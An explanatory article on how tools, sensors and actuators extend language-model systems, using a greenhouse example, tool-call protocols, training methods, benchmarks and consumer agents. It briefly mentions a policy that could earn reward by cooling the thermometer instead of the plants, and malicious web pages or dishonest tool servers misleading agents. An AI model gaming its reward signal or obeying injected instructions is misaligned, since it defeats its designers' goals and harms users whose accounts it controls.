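# How tools, sensors and actuators shape what AI systems can do, represent and aim at

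## What tools, sensors and actuators are

Tools, sensors and actuators are the parts of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that connect it to the world outside its trained network. Many current AI systems are built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text that continues whatever text it receives. On its own, such a model only takes in and produces text. Engineers extend it with calculators, search engines, cameras, web browsers, payment services and robot arms, and what the system can do depends heavily on which of these it has. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a test of how models learn how unfamiliar tools behave, gives three reasons for doing so: a model's knowledge stops growing when training ends, the model cannot act in the world, and it can be unreliable at operations as simple as addition.

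### One greenhouse, four assistants

Suppose a tomato grower asks a text-only AI assistant whether the greenhouse is too hot. The assistant can give a sensible general answer from the growing advice in its training data, which is fairly consistent. Hazelrigg and Maden (2026), in *High and HOT*, put the best range for tomatoes and similar crops at 70–75°F (21–24°C) and expect signs of stress above 85°F. Mississippi State University Extension's *Greenhouse Tomatoes* places the danger zone for fruit set somewhat above 90°F. But the assistant cannot tell the grower whether this greenhouse is too hot this afternoon, because nothing in the conversation depends on the temperature inside it. A weather report would not settle the question either, because an unshaded tunnel can pass 100°F while the air outside is in the high 90s, according to Rutgers' *High Temperatures and Effect on Tomato Pollination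 and Fruit Set*.

With a calculator, the assistant can convert 85°F to 29.4°C for the grower, whose thermometer shows Celsius, but it still doesn't know how warm the greenhouse is. The calculator is a *tool*, an external program or device that a model can ask to do something and that returns a result. A *tool call* is the model's request, a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool more narrowly, as a function interface to a computer program that runs outside the language model. The wider definition used here also includes devices.

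In the third version, a thermometer hangs in the greenhouse and the assistant receives its reading, 33°C. The thermometer is a *sensor*, meaning anything that turns part of the world into a signal the system receives. It is also a tool if the model has to request the reading, but not if the surrounding software pastes the reading into every message.

With a sensor comes a gap between two things that everyday speech runs together. The *state* is how the world is: the temperature at every leaf, the humidity, the water in the soil, the health of the roots. An *observation* is the part or trace of the state that reaches the system, in this case one number from one spot. The number also has an error. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, ran a small test greenhouse whose thermometer was accurate to ±0.5°C.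 With that instrument, a reading of 29.2°C leaves open on which side of the 29.4°C line the air really is. (Usage varies. In that paper "state" means the temperature alone, which is all their trained controller works from.)

The fourth assistant can open and close the vents. The vent motor is an *actuator*, which is anything through which the system's output changes the world. A payment interface is another example. Tools, sensors and actuators are all *channels*, which are routes by which information enters a system or influence leaves it. The chat window is also a channel, though it is easy to overlook. If the grower reads the thermometer and types "it's 33 degrees in here", the text-only assistant gets the same information a sensor would give it, and if the grower follows its advice about the vents, it has moved them indirectly.

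The fourth version exists in hardware. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used the same greenhouse, a box of 50 × 50 × 60 cm with a live plant, a 100-watt heater and a set of fans. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a prompt with the target temperature, the current temperature and the temperature outside the box, and the model answered with a heater setting and a fan command. With no other help, it followed a changing target reasonably well. The actuators also limit what the model can do. In the paper's equation for the heat in the box, the fan's cooling is proportional to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, so it falls to zero when the two are equal. On a 35°C day, even a very capable assistant could not bring the greenhouse down to 24°C by adjusting the vents.

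Software tools can also work like sensors or actuators. The agent in *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) builds a tree of categories using one tool that only inspects the tree and others that modify it.

### Tokens, context and the agent loop

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and appends it, and the model repeats the step on the longer text. The *context window* is all the text the model can refer to while it does this, including the answer it is producing. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model. It equates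 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages.

When the calculator or the thermometer returns a value, the software adds it to the same context window and the model continues from there. Space in the window is limited, and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills up. A constant stream of readings therefore uses up space and makes recall less accurate, even when every reading is correct.

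An *agent* is a system that repeatedly observes and acts, so that each action can respond to the effects of the last. For example, the assistant might read 33°C, open the vents halfway, read 31°C ten minutes later and open them fully. Without the second reading, it would have no way of noticing a jammed vent. Engineers call control without this kind of feedback open-loop control.

Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline cases. *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where the goal gives the loop a stopping point. Wang and colleagues start from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition, which requires sensors and actuators, and conclude that a model with only computation tools is arguably not an agent. A model that calls a calculator twenty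 times would therefore be an agent by Willison's definition but arguably not by the textbook one. The stricter definition is more useful for questions about a system's contact with the world, because this model neither affects nor is affected by anything outside the calculator.

Such loops can run for a long time. The developer Martin DeVido connected Claude to a tomato plant named Sol. According to *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, on dri.es, Claude receives camera images and readings of temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture about every half hour, then sets a lamp, a heat mat, a fan and a water pump. Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by DeVido, reports that the plant lived for 100 days without human help, despite a crash on day 30. With only one plant, we can't tell whether a timer and a thermostat would have done as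 well. In software, observing and acting mostly mean reading and changing files. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model doing engineering work for days and delegating parts of it to more than a thousand subordinate agents.

*Embodiment* means having a body, which consists of sensors and actuators at some place in the physical world, arranged so that the system's own actions change what it senses next. It comes in degrees. A walking robot has a much richer body than the assistant with the thermometer and the vents, whose body is very limited and cannot move. An agent that edits web pages also affects what it senses next, but it has no body in this sense. However, researchers also use "embodied" for characters in simulated worlds such as the game Minecraft.

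### Policies, rewards, attempts and bits

A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, by which a system chooses its next output or action. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, receives a number called the *reward* at each step, and is adjusted to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the test greenhouse, Rasheed and colleagues gave a reward of zero for a perfect step and subtracted from it the temperature error, half the square of that error, 0.5 if the fan was on and up to 0.1 for the heater. At two degrees too warm with everything off, the reward is −4. Switching the fan on makes it −4.5 for that step, but the air cools and the penalties in the following steps are smaller, so a policy trained on the total reward can learn to use the fan. The details of the formula matter. When the researchers left out the penalties for the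 fan and heater, the trained policy kept the fan on for most of the experiment and had to heat continuously to compensate.

Researchers often let a model attempt the same problem several times. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 67%, because the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The metric does not measure whether anyone could tell which attempts succeeded.

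Information is measured in bits. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The answer to "Is it above 29.4°C?" gives one bit to someone who thinks the odds are even. A thermometer that picks out one of 64 equally likely temperatures gives six bits, because six yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining possibilities, narrow 64 down to one.

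### Computation-bound and information-bound gains

Both the calculator and the thermometer improve the assistant's answer, but they do so for different reasons, and a piece of notation makes the difference exact. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the execution of a tool call as

Exec(d, u; s) → (f, s′)

where d is the tool, u the input that the model supplies, s the state of the environment before the call, f the feedback that comes back and s′ the state afterwards. For the calculator, f depends on u alone. For the thermometer, f depends on s, which the model did not have. For the vents, s′ differs from s.

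A *computation-bound gain* is an improvement from a tool that works on information the model already has. The model could have found 29.4°C by writing out the arithmetic, but the calculator makes the result quicker and more dependable. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes a language model as a computer that uses its own text for memory, the way a person uses paper. An *information-bound gain* comes from a tool that supplies information the model lacked. No amount of working-out replaces that information, so a stronger model needs the thermometer as much as a weak one does, even if it may not need the calculator. If 64 temperatures are equally likely, a model without a thermometer has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the right one. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) makes the general point that a text-only model's chance of hitting on an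 unknown result falls exponentially with the uncertainty about it, while a model with the tool gets the result in a single call. Sixty-four independent guesses would include the right temperature nearly two times in three, but the model would have no way to tell which guess was right.

Many tools do both jobs. Wang and colleagues point out that a search engine computes which documents match a query and also fetches documents that the model has never had. The kind of gain a tool gives also depends on the model. For example, looking up the 85°F threshold adds information only if the model never learned it.

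The predictors that Rasheed and colleagues offered to GPT-4o are another mixed case: they compute how the temperature will respond to a given heater setting, and they carry information from 15 recorded runs of the real box. All versions followed the target, and the added tools, surprisingly, mostly changed the style of control without reliably lowering the error. The thermometer may be off by half a degree, so small differences between the versions mean little. In one logged case, the target was 30°C, and the predictor forecast 30.08°C at full heat and 28.93°C at 80%. GPT-4o chose 80%, reasoning that full heat might overshoot, and the log records 80% as the setting closest to the target, although the forecast for full heat was closer.

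More information, then, can improve an AI system's results but does not guarantee that it will. In *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026), three low-cost language models each ran four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year, at 48 sites whose crop, equipment and prices they had to discover by experiment. The models could read measurements while the crops grew in one condition, and saw only the totals for each finished crop in the other. The readings did not improve any model's final growing plan. Results were 0.30 to 0.76 euros per square metre lower with the readings, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The models planted all their crops in two batches, so mid-season readings never changed what they planted. This explains at most part of the result, because a numerical optimiser that staggered its plantings and used the readings also gained nothing from them.

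### What a system can do, represent and aim at

The terms *concept* and *goal* also need definitions, because both bring assumptions from human psychology. A *concept* is a distinction that a system can represent and use. An assistant that opens the vents when the air is too hot but leaves them shut when it is only warm uses the distinction between the two, whatever else it understands about heat. A *goal* is an outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed. If the assistant keeps adjusting the vents until the reading drops below 29°C, whatever the starting temperature, then a reading below 29°C is its goal in this sense. A goal may differ from what the designers wanted, or from the reward they specified.

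With these terms, three questions follow from the fact that an AI system meets the world only through its channels.

What an AI system can do depends on more than its reasoning. Wageningen University & Research's *Agros validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* describes an earlier trial in which a reinforcement-learning policy controlled the lamps, screens, carbon dioxide and heating for a real cucumber crop. Nobody had trained the policy to water or prune, so it could not control how those tasks affected the harvest.

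Sensors affect what the assistant can represent. If two states of the greenhouse always produce the same readings, the assistant can't tell them apart from those readings, though it may have learned words for the difference from its training text.

Channels also limit what a system can aim at, because designers can only reward what some channel measures. If a policy is rewarded for a low thermometer reading, it gets the same reward for cooling the thermometer as for cooling the plants.

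## How language models call tools and learn when to call them

### One tool call from start to finish

A language model only writes text, so a tool call needs a second program, the application, which reads the model's output and carries out any requests in it. Suppose the application behind the tomato grower's assistant offers a thermometer tool, `read_temperature`. Before the conversation starts, the application puts a description of the tool into the context window. The description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a *schema*, a formal list of the inputs it accepts. Here the only input is a greenhouse bench number.

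The grower asks whether bench 3 is too hot. The model's training has made a request more likely here than a reply, so its next tokens spell out a structured message:

`{"id": "call_01", "name": "read_temperature", "input": {"bench": 3}}`

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists these fields for the company's own models. The id lets the application match each result to its request when the model makes several requests at once. After writing a request, the model stops. The application runs the code that queries the thermometer, gets 33°C, and adds the result to the conversation under the same id. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can answer that bench 3 is too hot or make another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a loop that continues as long as the model's output ends in a request for a tool.

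The model receives the tool's description and result, but never its code. If the description leaves out that the thermometer hangs in direct sun, the model can't detect that the reading is too high. Each call also adds at least one round trip between the application and the model, so Anthropic advises developers against tools for jobs such as translation and summarising, which the model can do from its training alone.

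### The Model Context Protocol

If ten applications each need a separate connector for each of a hundred services, developers have to write a thousand connectors. With a shared standard, they write one piece of software per application and one per service, 110 in all. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard of this kind, and its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. A company that wants models to reach its service runs an MCP server, and the AI application contains a client that connects to it.

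In the Model Context Protocol, a client mainly uses two messages to work with a server's tools. It sends `tools/list` to get their names, descriptions and schemas, and `tools/call` to call one of them with the inputs it supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, separates two kinds of error. A call to a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely fix. If a flight search has a departure date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation, so that the model can correct the date and try again.

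The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request is now independent. A server that keeps a shopping basket between calls has to return an identifier for the basket, and the model has to copy it into every later call. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this works better than hiding the information in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But the model can lose access to the basket if it miscopies the identifier.

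MCP standardises the exchange of messages but leaves the use of the model to the application, according to the overview in Model Context Protocol (2026). For safety, the specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, but an application can ignore this and still comply. The specification does require clients to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless they trust the server, because a dishonest server could describe a tool that deletes files as harmless.

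Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory and more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP clients and servers. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

### Computer use

Much software has no MCP server or other programming interface. *Computer use* lets the model operate such software through the same interface a person uses. The application sends a screenshot, the model replies with a structured message requesting an action, such as clicking at certain pixel coordinates or typing some text, and the application performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. If the grower's vents run from an old Windows program, the model can find the "Open" button in the screenshot and click it. The loop is the same as for the thermometer,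 with the screenshot as the sensor and the mouse and keyboard as the actuators.

AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* lists versions of Anthropic's computer tool from October 2024 to November 2025, each of which works only with certain models. This is because Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs that use the exact message formats of its standard tools, including the computer tool. Anthropic reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own tool for the same job.

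*The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested three web agent designs on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and found that adding dedicated tools generally increased the number of tokens the agents used, even though a tool can do in one call what takes many steps of clicking through menus. The increase was largest for the agent with the biggest tool library, which spent extra steps finding, choosing and inspecting tools.

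### Two early methods: Toolformer and ReAct

Nothing in ordinary text teaches a model when to stop and call a calculator. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to create such examples without human labels. They had a model insert possible tool calls into existing text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. The measure is the *loss*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next:

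L(z) = − Σⱼ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | z, earlier text)

Here z is whatever the researchers put in front of the text, the xⱼ are the tokens that follow, and the weights wⱼ shrink with distance, so only the next few tokens count. The researchers keep a call if L(call with result) is lower than both L(nothing) and L(call without result) by at least a set margin. The second comparison ensures that the result itself helps, not just the wording of the request.

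In the sentence "The greenhouse reached 85°F, or 29.4°C", a calculator call could help the model predict "29.4", treated here as one token. If the model gives that token a probability of 10% unaided and 90% after seeing the calculator's output, the loss on it falls from 2.3 to 0.1, and the filter keeps the call. A calendar call in the same place would not help, so the filter removes it. The researchers then trained the model further on the text with the remaining calls in it.

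The filter can identify a useful call only if its result agrees with existing text. Calls to a live thermometer would usually fail this test, because today's reading is unlikely to match the temperature in an old gardening article. The method also generated each call separately, so the model did not learn to use one tool's result as input to another.

The strength of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was chaining tool calls. Its prompts contained a few worked examples that alternated between written thoughts, actions and observations. When asked which of two magazines is older, the model would write that it needs both founding dates, search for one magazine, read the result, note that the other date is still missing, and search again. The thoughts change nothing outside the model, but they keep the plan in the context window, where the model can revise it after each result. Current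 reasoning models follow much the same pattern without needing examples in the prompt.

### Reinforcement learning on final answers

Both methods limit the model to examples, whether the examples come from a filter or from a prompt. Reinforcement learning lets the model find out for itself which calls pay off. The model attempts the same problem several times with tools available, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, then turns the rewards into an *advantage* for each attempt:

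A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The two correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six others about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the others a little less likely. Over thousands of problems, calls that tend to lead to correct answers become more common, without anyone having to judge individual calls. However, a pointless search in a successful attempt gets the same boost as the step that solved the problem.

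Tool results complicate this. The text of an attempt contains the model's own words and also the documents that a search engine returned. Without a correction, training would push the model to write those documents itself, although it only received them. The remedy is to multiply each token's contribution to the update by a mask m:

update = Σₜ mₜ · A · ∇ log π(yₜ | problem, earlier tokens)

π(yₜ | …) is the probability that the policy gives to token yₜ, and ∇ stands for the direction in which the network's weights would have to change to raise it. The mask is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool. The model still reads the documents and can base its next words on them, but it gets neither credit nor blame for their wording. *Search-R1* (2025), which trained language models to use a search engine in this way, compared the two versions on a model with seven billion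 parameters. With the mask, the model improved more and the training was more stable. *R-Search* (2025) uses the same mask, but has the model write out the relevant evidence in its own words after each search, and includes those words in the training. (Whether such training widens the range of questions a search agent can answer is a separate matter, which belongs with search engines.)

### A full training recipe from 2026

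A reward for correct answers can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gave two Qwen3 reasoning models access to Python, but the models almost never used it. The larger one, with 30 billion parameters, made practically no calls in 400 attempts at hard mathematics problems. The researchers therefore trained the models on worked solutions from a stronger model before using reinforcement learning.

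The researchers chose a teacher for its coding style. Two candidates solved the same share of problems on a competition test, but one wrote many short pieces of code that built on each other, while the other wrote long programs that started from scratch each time. A small model that learned from the first teacher was more accurate than one that learned from the second, and its answers were about half as long. The researchers also picked training problems on which the teacher did much better with Python than without. The small model scored 75.0% on the HMMT 2025 competition when trained on these problems, up from 69.6% with randomly chosen ones.

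Training only on solutions with code made the small model worse at solving problems without access to Python. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It still wrote programs, made up their outputs, and in 44% of attempts ran out of space before giving an answer. Adding solutions without code to the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%.

When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning also mattered. After one pass through the worked solutions, the 30-billion-parameter model called Python often but badly, and reinforcement learning collapsed. After eight passes, it succeeded. After sixteen, the model scored higher going into reinforcement learning than it had after eight, but training collapsed again, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the teacher's habits. They gave no reward for tool calls during reinforcement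 learning, since a model could collect it with useless calls. Instead, they chose problems hard enough that running code would help.

The scores of the larger model, in percent, allow a rough separation of what the training added from what Python added:

| Test | Before training, no Python | After training, no Python | After training, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
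| HMMT 2025 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| APEX 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

The last two columns show the same network, so the difference of 10 to 17 points between them is almost purely a computation-bound gain. The next section covers the proofs that code execution extends what a model can do.

### How researchers test tool use

The simplest tests check the form of a call. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, for example, compares the tool name and inputs in a model's message with the expected ones. Such tests are easy to run and catch failures, but a model can learn the format long before it uses tools well. When Cheng and colleagues began training on worked solutions, the number of calls rose sharply while accuracy dropped.

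Other tests measure whether a model succeeds every time. Pass@k counts one success in k attempts as enough, which is little use to someone who lets an agent change airline bookings. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the chance that all k attempts succeed, using simulated customer-service conversations. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes eight attempts in a row only 43% of the time. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try, and its chance of eight successes out of eight on the retail tasks was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, but even a small failure rate still adds up over repeated attempts.

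Tests of whole tasks measure only the outcome. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent has to repair a real software project so that the project's own tests pass. Success rates on such tasks don't reflect cost, which varies widely with the set of tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) replaced coding agents' usual tools with a single tool for running code. For OpenAI's Codex, the cost per task fell by 19.9%, because the agent could combine several operations in one call. For Claude it rose by 14.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the paper recommends leaving Claude its file-editing tools. The best set of tools for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

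### Where calls do harm

Offering a tool can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't use it. In the BeyondAIME trial by Cheng and colleagues, the untrained 30-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% without Python and 58.0% with it, although it made almost no calls. With 400 attempts, this eight-point drop is unlikely to be chance, though the smaller model's four-point drop could be.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call losses of this kind the "tool-use tax" and split them into parts. They gave three models school mathematics problems, most of them with added sentences that were on topic but useless, and compared four versions of the task. In the plain version, the model reasons in text. In the next, the prompt has the format for tool calls, but there are no tools. Then the model can call a calculator, but gets back a dummy result. In the full version, the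 calculator works. The change in accuracy from each version to the next adds up to the total:

Acc(full) − Acc(plain) = Δ(format) + Δ(protocol) + Δ(execution)

The prompt format lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, by 4.0 points and the protocol lowered it by 37.9, while working execution raised it by 27.8. Overall, its accuracy fell 14.1 points, from 90.7% to 76.6%. Qwen3-4B lost 33.4 points. Of the problems that GPT-4.1-mini got wrong with the calculator, it had solved about 70% in the plain version.

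The net loss is solid, but the split is open to question. A model that asks for a product and gets back a dummy value is hurt by the useless result as well as by the protocol, and a working calculator removes the harm from the useless result. Some of the 37.9 points may therefore be due to neither the message format nor the loop. Another test in the paper gives better evidence that the protocol itself lowers accuracy. When the researchers replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1-mini still reached only 82.2%, less than it scored by reasoning in text. The useless sentences, which the paper presents as the setting in which the loss appears, don't explain it either, because the gap was 17.8 points on the problems without them.

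These results may carry over only partly to other tools. The models were small or already dated in 2026, and they could do school arithmetic without a tool, so the calculator had little to add. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the net loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 points. But there too every version received the same passages, and the search tool could only return sentences the model already had. The study therefore measures the overhead of tools that bring in no new information. A thermometer may carry the same overhead, but a model can't get a temperature reading by reasoning in text. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small gate that can make the model take another tool step before it answers, which recovered part of the loss.

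A tool can also make a wrong answer look right. In one case from Cheng and colleagues, a model counting distinct arrangements got 75.625, which can't be right because a count must be a whole number. It then used Python to check, but it copied its wrong assumptions into the program and used integer division, so the output was 75. The model gave this plausible whole number as its answer, but the correct count was 88.

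### What consumer agents can reach in late 2026

A bad tool call on a mathematics problem leads to a wrong answer, but personal agents run the same loop with access to someone's email account and credit card. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. The accounts a user can connect include email and calendars from Google, Microsoft and iCloud, and files in Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Finding the new price supplies information the Dot lacked, and the refund request has effects outside the conversation.

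Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent, Muse, that can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for the user. Muse connects to services such as Google Workspace, OpenTable, Spotify and Apple Health, and Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* adds that it can build its own connection to any service with a public API. Its list of tools is therefore no longer fixed in advance. Users can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, which gives it a sensor but no actuator in that account.

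Both companies put checks between the model's request and its execution. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, where a separate agent, Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, so a malicious web page cannot trick it into revealing them, but might still trick it into misusing an account. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, but completes tasks that count as low-risk without asking, and Meta still expects it to make mistakes.

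OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet for purchases in November 2026, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user confirms each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the shop receives a substitute token instead of the card number. Companies including Delta, United Airlines and Amazon ban purchases by AI agents, even when the user approves them.

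## Running code and using external memory

### Ten million cases in a few dozen tokens

Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers up to ten million are divisible by the sum of their own digits. A language model with a Python interpreter, a program that runs code written in the Python language, can find out with one line:

`sum(n % sum(map(int, str(n))) == 0 for n in range(1, 10_000_001))`

The line of code takes only a few dozen tokens because it describes the steps once and the interpreter carries them out outside the context window. Raising the limit to a billion would add only one or two tokens. A model that reasons in text has to write out every case, starting with "1 is divisible by 1" and "2 is divisible by 2". At ten tokens a case, that comes to 100 million tokens, a hundred times the context window of Claude Fable 5.2.

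In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Heng Lin and Zhongwen Xu make the same comparison for other standard algorithms. Solving 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns takes a single call to a numerical library. A written solution must include a million coefficients, and the length of the full arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations. The call uses few tokens only if the coefficients are already in a file, because typing a million coefficients into the prompt would also fill the context window.

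Sometimes a shortcut can replace a loop. A text-only model can count the numbers up to ten million that are divisible by 3 with one division, which gives 3,333,333. Short code can also take too long to run. A loop over 2¹⁰⁰ cases can be written in a few dozen tokens, but at a billion cases per second it would run for about 40 trillion years.

### Support, empirical support and feasible support

To prove that tools extend what a model can do, one first has to define what a model can do. The *support* of a model is the set of all texts that it produces with a probability above zero:

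supp(p) = { y : p(y | x) > 0 }

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model p gives to the text y after the prompt x. This definition alone is too broad, because language models compute the probability of each token with softmax, a function whose output is never exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text therefore has a nonzero probability, unless the software forbids certain tokens. For example, a correct proof of a hard theorem is in the support of any language model, including an untrained one.

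The *empirical support* contains only the texts whose probability reaches a threshold ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

If ε is one in a thousand, the empirical support is roughly what someone could expect to see within a few thousand attempts.

Lin and Xu group together all texts that carry out the same algorithm. An algorithm is in the *feasible support* under a token budget B if at least one of its texts has a probability above zero and uses no more than B tokens, counting the prompt, everything the model writes, and everything that passes to and from the tools. Softmax almost always makes the probability positive, so an untrained network with access to Python has the same feasible support as a well-trained one. Feasible support therefore measures whether a solution fits within the token budget, without considering whether the model would ever find it.

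### The first theorem: a function that a text model can only guess

The first theorem in Lin and Xu is about empirical support. It holds that for some threshold ε and some family of problems, a model with a tool has a strictly larger empirical support than the same model without it. The proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that answers every new question with m random bits and repeats its answer if it gets the same question again. The solution y* has to contain the device's answer to a particular question. A model with access to the device can simply ask, while a text-only model has to guess all m bits. If the two models are otherwise identical, then

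q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2⁻ᵐ

where q is the text-only model and p the model with the tool. Suppose m is 20 and the model with the tool produces the solution half the time. The text-only model then produces it about once in two million attempts. Any threshold between these two probabilities, such as one in a thousand, puts the solution in one empirical support and keeps it out of the other.

This part of the proof is sound, but a random oracle is a poor model of a Python interpreter. Nothing in the problem determines the oracle's random bits, so the text-only model lacks information, like the assistant without a thermometer. A Python interpreter's result, however, depends only on the program it receives. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealisation of cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure that a text-only model could in principle work through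 step by step. The theorem therefore proves that some gains are information-bound. It fits sensors and search engines. These also help with facts that a model has no room to store, a limit that the next section covers. The gain from running code is computation-bound and needs a different argument.

The proof also has a gap. To show that a tool never takes away a solution, Lin and Xu argue that a model can always ignore the tool. This shows that the model with the tool gives each plain text a probability above zero, but the theorem needs a probability of at least ε. A model that assigns some probability to tool calls has less left for plain text, so a solution just above the threshold can drop below it. Having a tool available can also hurt a real model that rarely uses it. The larger model that Cheng and colleagues tested before training lost accuracy when Python was available, although it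 made almost no calls.

### The second theorem: a limited token budget

The second theorem applies to running code because it is based on token use. According to the printed statement, for any non-trivial class of algorithmic problems there is a problem size n_B such that, for any token budget B, the text-only model has a strictly smaller feasible support than the model with a tool.

The order of "there is" and "for any" matters here. Read literally, one problem size has to be too large for every budget, and that is false. Ten million cases at ten tokens each fit into a budget of a little over 100 million tokens. The proof goes in the opposite order: it starts from a budget B and then chooses a problem so large that the written steps exceed it. What it establishes is therefore

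for every B there is an n_B such that supp_B(text only) ⊂ supp_B(with tool)

provided that B leaves room for the program itself. The corrected theorem is still useful, because every real model has a limited window, and some problems will always be too large to write out in it. But it doesn't identify any problem that stays out of reach as windows grow. It also compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so a text-only model may still reach the answer by a shorter one.

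Lin and Xu give an informal version of the same reasoning for external memory. Suppose a sensor records the temperature in a greenhouse every minute. A year of data contains 525,600 readings, or about five million tokens at ten tokens each, which is too many for a context window of one million. If a tool keeps the readings in a file, the model can query it for the hottest hour in July and get back a single line. Each query uses a few tokens, however large the file becomes.

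### Competition mathematics with and without Python

Lin and Xu also tested how much Python adds in practice. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems with Python available. They compared it with Qwen3-8B working only in text, allowing up to 256 attempts per problem. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, and Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection whose answers a program can check reliably. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

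| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The AIME results at 256 attempts are weak evidence. Each edition has 30 problems, so the gaps are two and three problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would guess correctly at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

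Omni-MATH-512 is more informative. With Python, the trained model solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the benchmark) that the text-only model never solved, and it failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts could easily go unsolved in the next 256.

Python helped most on problems that standard algorithms can solve, but it also helped on more abstract ones. To compare them, Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate each problem from 1 (purely abstract) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it directly). Python added about 9 points at 256 attempts even on the least algorithmic problems.

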